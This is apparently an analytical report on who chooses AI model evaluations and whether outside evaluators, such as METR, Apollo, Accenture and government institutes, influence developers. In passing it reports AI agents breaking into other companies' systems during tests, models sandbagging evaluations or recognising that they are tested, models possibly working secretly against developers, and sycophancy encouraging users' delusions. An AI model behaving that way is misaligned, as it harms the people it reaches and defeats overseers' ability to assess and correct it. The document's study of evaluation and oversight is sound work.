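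Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

In August, the White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that officials hadn't explained which metrics they would use or how they would report results. Officials also wouldn't say who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*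 that the framework was still unpublished.

Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train on published questions and attackers could use a detailed hacking test. But the government could publish the abilities it measures, the threshold and the margin of error without releasing any tasks. Without that information, outsiders can't judge whether the test measures what officials think it does, or whether a model just below the threshold is meaningfully safer than one just above it.

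The order also left the center's role unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, expected the new process to build on the center's evaluations. But Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order gave the center's work to a new group, and that its ability to publish findings was in doubt. The center later published its assessment of GLM-5.2, so the reported restriction on publishing can't have been complete. CISA, one of the three agencies in charge, had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute.

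The center's independence from the White House is also uncertain. In April 2026 the administration reversed its plan to make a former Anthropic researcher the center's director. In November the Associated Press reported that staff were informally answering to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The White House also uses a non-binding accord with developers that gives them until the end of December to hire outside safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

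### Who chooses the tests under EU law

The EU has written evaluation into its AI Act, but the Act contains no single official exam. Different provisions give the choice of test to different people:

| Part of the Act | Purpose | Who chooses the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 | Measuring the accuracy and robustness of high-risk systems | The Commission encourages others to develop benchmarks |
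| Article 51 and Annex XIII | Deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks | The Commission |
| Article 55 | Evaluating those models and reducing their risks | The developer, following standard, up-to-date methods |
| Article 58 | Supervised trials of new systems | National authorities and participating companies |
| Article 92 | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risks | The European AI Office or experts it appoints |

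A developer can become subject to the rules on systemic risk without any benchmark result. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. With the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 1.2 \times 10^{25}$$

This is just above the threshold, and with 15 trillion tokens the model would fall just below it. Benchmarks matter more when the Commission considers a model below the threshold, or when a developer argues that a model above it shouldn't count.

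Developers can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply. It requires those with the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluations must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test. Developers still choose most of the tests, but one that drops manipulation from its list, as OpenAI did in its own framework, doesn't fully follow the Code.

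The Commission's own researchers are wary of relying on benchmarks. Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviews about 110 publications and concludes that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they test. The review selected publications that were mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, so it can't show how common the many problems it identifies are.

Researchers have shown that a model can be made to underperform on a test deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. This is especially awkward for a regulator. A developer wants a high score in a release announcement, but may prefer a low one if a high score brings extra legal duties. It could get a low score by not trying very hard to bring out the model's abilities. The AI Office's power to run its own evaluations helps protect against this, provided it has enough skilled staff.

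### Grants, tenders and purchases

Governments can also pay for tests that they lack the staff to develop. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, with separate lots for subjects such as weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation. METR has a contract with the AI Office for this kind of work. In 2024 Britain's institute went beyond testing individual models and opened a grant programme for research on AI's effects across society, such as deepfakes and failures in health care.

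This money gives evaluators a reason to work on subjects that companies and donors have neglected. But officials still choose the subjects, and a tender with fixed lots leaves little room for dangers that nobody foresaw when the Commission wrote it.

The American center has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit whose software could let evaluators test a model without seeing the developer's private data, according to NIST. American agencies can contribute staff and equipment under such agreements, but not money. The center also helps evaluate AI systems that the federal government is considering buying. Developers have a reason to cooperate with those tests because they want the sale.

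### What the institutes agree on

Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of state AI institutes founded in November 2024. It was previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document when members met in Seoul that year.

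*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can score. It tells them to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, read some of the questions themselves, and check automatic scores against human judgements. It also warns that automatic scoring creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily mark, which has probably contributed to the abundance of coding and mathematics tests.

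This advice is sensible but covers relatively little of what the institutes do. The document leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. An evaluator couldn't use it to design something like Zero Energy. The network plans to work on agents next, and the American center is taking comments until February 2027 on separate draft guidance for studies of how much models help people, according to NIST.

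Members have also avoided deciding which subjects to test. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agree that evaluators should have clear objectives, report uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They leave open what evaluators should measure first and whether to start from a theory of how a model could cause harm. Common methods make it easier to compare results from London and Singapore, but each government can still decline to test subjects it doesn't want to know about.

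### Should the law decide?

The best argument for letting governments choose what to test is that they can measure harms that no customer will pay to uncover, and they answer to voters for the choice. They also don't need developers' business. But both institutes depend on developers' cooperation, and ministers in both countries changed their institute's priorities without passing a law. National-security officials are also likely to care more about hacking than about errors in a benefits system.

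Ho and colleagues want to give evaluation a firmer legal basis, and argue that American law already contains much of what is needed. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires federal agencies to set goals and measure their progress, and procurement rules let agencies insist on testing what they buy. Private buyers have no such duty. The article describes a law school that employed experts in AI governance but almost signed a contract forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The clause was removed only after last-minute negotiations.

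They would also change the kind of evidence that agencies collect. A benchmark can show that a medical tool identifies diseases accurately, but not that patients do better when doctors use it. To find that out, a hospital system could introduce the tool at randomly chosen sites first and compare their patients with those elsewhere. This takes longer than running a benchmark, but it measures the patient outcomes that the hospital is paying to improve.

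Ho and colleagues argue that rules based on presidential orders are fragile because the next president can rescind them. What happened to ARIA supports this. Their other main example supports it less clearly, because the Trump administration replaced Biden's categories of risky government AI but kept requirements for testing before use, impact assessments and monitoring afterwards.

A statute doesn't guarantee useful measurement either. By the article's own account, agencies learned to satisfy the 1993 law by setting goals they knew they could meet. The Social Security Administration, for example, aims to process initial disability claims in 215 days and promotes automation as a way to do so. Its plan includes little about how often the automated tools make mistakes, and the agency could meet its target while wrongly rejecting more people.

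The proposal suits AI that the government buys much better than it addresses the dangers of unreleased models, because a procurement rule can't make a developer hand over a model it isn't selling. Congress could cover unreleased models by giving the center a permanent duty to test them and publish the results, and by requiring developers to provide access. Agencies could start sooner with the systems they buy by refusing any product they aren't allowed to test and by publishing error rates alongside processing times.

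## Whether outside evaluation has changed what companies do

A government agency can refuse to buy a product that it isn't allowed to test. Most outside evaluators lack this power and can only publish their findings or share them privately. To show that a test influenced a company, we would want evidence that the company changed something after the test, gave the test as its reason, and went further than similar untested companies. There should also be no better explanation, such as a lawsuit or a change in customer demand. Most cases meet only one or two of these conditions.

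A company might respond to an outside evaluation by reporting its score, adopting the test for its own use, changing a product, or changing what its researchers work on. Reporting a score takes little effort, while a new research priority can redirect hundreds of people. But outsiders rarely see research priorities change, and companies usually have several reasons for changing them.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

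The best-designed evidence is fairly old and concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In April and May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three such programs, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. Quartz reported that they used 1,270 pictures of lawmakers from three African and three Nordic countries. They published the results in February 2018 as Gender Shades and named the companies.

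According to the MIT Media Lab, no program got the gender of light-skinned men wrong more than 0.8% of the time. For darker-skinned women, The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* gives error rates of 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Megvii's Face++ and close to 35% for IBM.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested these on the same pictures, along with programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The error rates for darker-skinned women were:

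| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The products clearly changed soon after the audit, and at least one company gave a reason. When Microsoft announced its update in June 2018, it said the changes addressed concerns that such programs recognised the gender of light-skinned people more accurately than that of dark-skinned people.

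The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested them in 2017, so their improvement since then is unknown. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% then, it would have improved slightly more than IBM without being named. The sample also includes only five companies. If the audit had made no difference and the companies had ranked in random order, the three named ones would still have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose three companies out of five.

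Routine updates could explain part of the improvement. The programs already made almost no mistakes on light-skinned men, so any general improvement had to show up mostly in the other groups. But Megvii's error rate for the group the audit had highlighted fell by 30 percentage points in months. The audit probably caused much of this drop, or at least made it happen sooner. How much ordinary users benefited is less certain, because the follow-up used the same portraits of politicians, and the companies knew what kind of picture to prepare for.

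Buolamwini and Gebru had some advantages that people who test frontier models often lack. Each picture had an agreed answer, a company could fix the fault without giving up anything its customers wanted, and all three programs were on sale, so the researchers didn't need the companies' cooperation. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel reserve the term "third-party" for evaluators who, like Buolamwini and Gebru, have no contract with the company. They call contracted evaluators "second-party" and recognize that some evaluators fall between the two. They warn that companies' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, which can deter people from looking for flaws. They want companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

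### ARC Prize: a test that developers adopted

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program could work out a new rule from a few examples. Leading developers paid them little attention until ARC Prize began offering large rewards in 2024. That December OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score that ARC Prize had checked. By late 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI were quoting ARC scores for new models too.

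Developers have adopted ARC Prize's test, and there is some evidence that it has been used in training. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had used 75% of the public training puzzles to train the version of o3 it submitted. The rules allowed this because those puzzles are meant for practice.

It is much harder to show that ARC changed developers' methods. Three months before it announced o3, OpenAI had released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and had promoted it mainly with results in mathematics, science and programming. The puzzles gave OpenAI a striking way to show what this approach could do, but the company would almost certainly have pursued it anyway. In the later dispute over ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI raised a model's score by changing what it could remember between moves, without retraining it.

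ARC probably influenced small teams more than frontier developers. Many leading entries in the 2024 contest retrained their models on each puzzle's examples during the test, and winners had to publish their code. Those teams had entered specifically to solve ARC, so nothing else explains why they chose that problem. Frontier developers have to consider their customers, who don't buy models to solve coloured-grid puzzles.

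### How developers use METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be before a model is as likely to fail as to succeed. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is 50%.

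Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, and $\beta$ is 0.6. Its chance of success is about 77% on a 30-minute task and 23% on an eight-hour one. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon is only about 24 minutes, so anyone who quotes a time horizon needs to give the success rate as well.

OpenAI lists the measure among the outside assessments it arranged for GPT-5, and says such assessments supplement tests under its own Preparedness Framework. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, it had similarly written that outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, added "an additional layer of validation for key risks". OpenAI had given these groups early versions of o3 as well as the launch candidates.

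A result used this way can reassure readers and might occasionally alarm the company, but OpenAI still relies mainly on its own tests to decide whether to release a model. This is good evidence that developers report METR's measure, but weak evidence that it affects their plans. Developers have also been building agents that can work for longer, but they had a strong reason to do so without METR, because businesses want to hand whole projects over to agents.

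Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's attempt to combine many benchmarks into one scale. A company that adapts an outside index can be influenced by its creator's idea of progress, even if the company never publishes a score.

### Tests that followed complaints and a lawsuit

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Over the following months, users and journalists described people who had become attached to ChatGPT or whose delusions it had encouraged. In August the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. In October OpenAI announced that its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover other mental-health emergencies and emotional reliance.

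OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental-health experts, and it changed the product as well as the tests. In deliberately difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, its automated grader rated an updated GPT-5 as behaving the way OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, chose the conversations and ran the grader. Because the conversations were chosen to be hard, neither figure measures how often ChatGPT behaves badly in ordinary use.

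The order of events makes public pressure the most likely cause. Seven more lawsuits came in November, after the announcement, so they can't have prompted it. OpenAI's own research on emotional reliance might eventually have led to a launch test. But harm to users, and the attention it drew, probably led OpenAI to add the test when a published sycophancy benchmark had not.

### A promise of employee-like access

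In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. This and later incidents strengthened calls for outsiders to watch AI companies more closely. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and the risk can depend on the company's monitoring as much as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested.

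In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said the evaluators should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

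METR already had people working at Anthropic before the pledge. Its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research there ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The pledge can't have prompted that project, though it may have widened METR's access.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, for three main reasons: METR isn't independent enough, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. To question METR's independence, Gyges cites its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and also points to its donors and the free tokens it accepts from developers.

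Staffing limits what METR can cover. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for a little over 11 weeks, or about half a year of work for one person. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. That much work is enough to investigate one question, but far from enough to supervise a company. Small teams can still find important problems, and financial auditors are also far outnumbered by the people they audit.

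The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't remove its government supervisor, whose agency can punish the bank, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR's only sanction would be to say so publicly, which could embarrass the company but couldn't stop a training run.

### The Forum's conditions and Accenture

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, with more than 100 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions call for evaluators to be financially independent and for each company to admit several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, speak directly to the board and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits. Companies would be allowed to redact evidence only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests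 such as customers' information, intellectual property and public safety.

The same day, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will try to defeat the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models and assess how well the models keep to their intended goals. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, more than 13 times what METR wanted for its three lines of work in 2026.

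Accenture already used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, more widely than any other customer. It therefore seems to fail the Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. It may be less vulnerable than METR to pressure from Anthropic, since a large consultancy could survive losing Anthropic's business, but its managers have more to gain from a good relationship.

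Anthropic acknowledged the funding problem. It said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source existed yet, so it would pay directly. That is a reasonable excuse for starting to pay directly but a weak one for still doing so after five years, because Anthropic could help set up a fund in the meantime.

### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

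- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that does the same
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

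The accord requires much less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A company could comply by having an auditor visit once a year, see a sample of records and report privately to the board. None of the four layers includes employee-like access or a public report. The accord extended outside review to companies that might not have arranged it themselves, but it gave companies that had promised more an easier standard to meet.

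### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic explained that it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally.

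METR's team had six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement in a Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Under these terms, METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

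As written, this comes close to what Amodei promised. But the assessment METR published three weeks later was heavily redacted under a broader rule, which METR said let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR had begun the work in August, so an earlier agreement may have applied. The next report that METR starts and finishes under the October terms will be a better test of them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

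OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to sign. But he argues the terms don't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz sees this as an apparent retreat from the pledge, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

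OpenAI says it bases access on what each evaluation needs. Access may include unreleased versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

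METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and he seems right, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI improve its models.

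Here is how Anthropic's terms for METR compare with OpenAI's for Apollo:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
| Publication | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
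| Comments on redactions | METR can say whether they are justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages openness | Apollo can publish information from them only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |

The rule about conversations seems the most restrictive. A worried employee might tell Apollo something that no document records, and hearing such things is one of the main reasons to have evaluators on site. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, but can't publish the information unless it finds proof elsewhere. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but a fairer version would let an evaluator publish a serious warning as unconfirmed, with the company's reply beside it.

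### Parliament asks for the missing evidence

METR's report on Anthropic also led to a dispute about who else may see the evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, which used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, gave 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

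When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Readers would want the underlying evidence to choose between them. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of what Anthropic redacted.

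On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for science and business, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

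Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic has more than a commercial reason for redaction, since faster rivals would also undermine Amodei's call to slow down. But a confidential copy would address most of that concern, though it could still leak. If Parliament can't see the evidence even in confidence, it has to trust an evaluator that Anthropic chose.

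### Signs of influence at Anthropic

Embedded evaluation is too new to judge fairly, but METR's earlier reviews provide some evidence. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. In May METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original, and expected Anthropic to revise the report along the lines anticipated in the update.

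That would be a real effect, because the revision came after the criticism and was obviously connected to it. But the revision concerns how Anthropic justified its conclusion, and doesn't show that Anthropic changed a model or stopped a project.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Without METR's access, the public wouldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

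By December Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's finding of "around twice the rate", which might look like a change of position. But the two figures measure different things. The August statement was about the effect of AI alone, while METR's estimate covers everything that had sped up progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If we count the acceleration as the extra progress above the old rate, AI alone would account for

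$$1 + 0.8 \times (2 - 1) = 1.8$$

times the old rate. That is still below two, so Anthropic could have agreed with METR without changing its mind.

Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic released a later version. The advice may have influenced that decision, but developers routinely replace early versions and Anthropic had its own tests, so we can't tell how much the advice contributed.

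### How to find out whether embedding works

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of METR's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Giving six people laptops shows that a company is willing to be examined, but not what they found or whether anyone acted on it.

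Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Readers can partly judge access and resources from the published terms, but they can't see how decisions are made. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims, which would at least make the findings easier to compare with what the company does next.

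Counting incidents would be a poor way to measure whether outside evaluation works, because a company with good evaluators may discover more incidents than before even if its models are behaving better. Comparing companies would also be difficult, because those most willing to let evaluators in may already be the most careful.

A simpler method would be for each company to record what it plans to do with a model before the evaluators report, including the release date, the safeguards and any further training. It could give a sealed copy to the board committee that the accord already calls for, and publish both the plan and the final decision a few months later. If a company kept to its plan every time the evaluators reported serious problems, we would know that their findings had little effect on its decisions. An unchanged plan alone wouldn't prove that the evaluation was useless, since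 the evaluators might have found nothing wrong.
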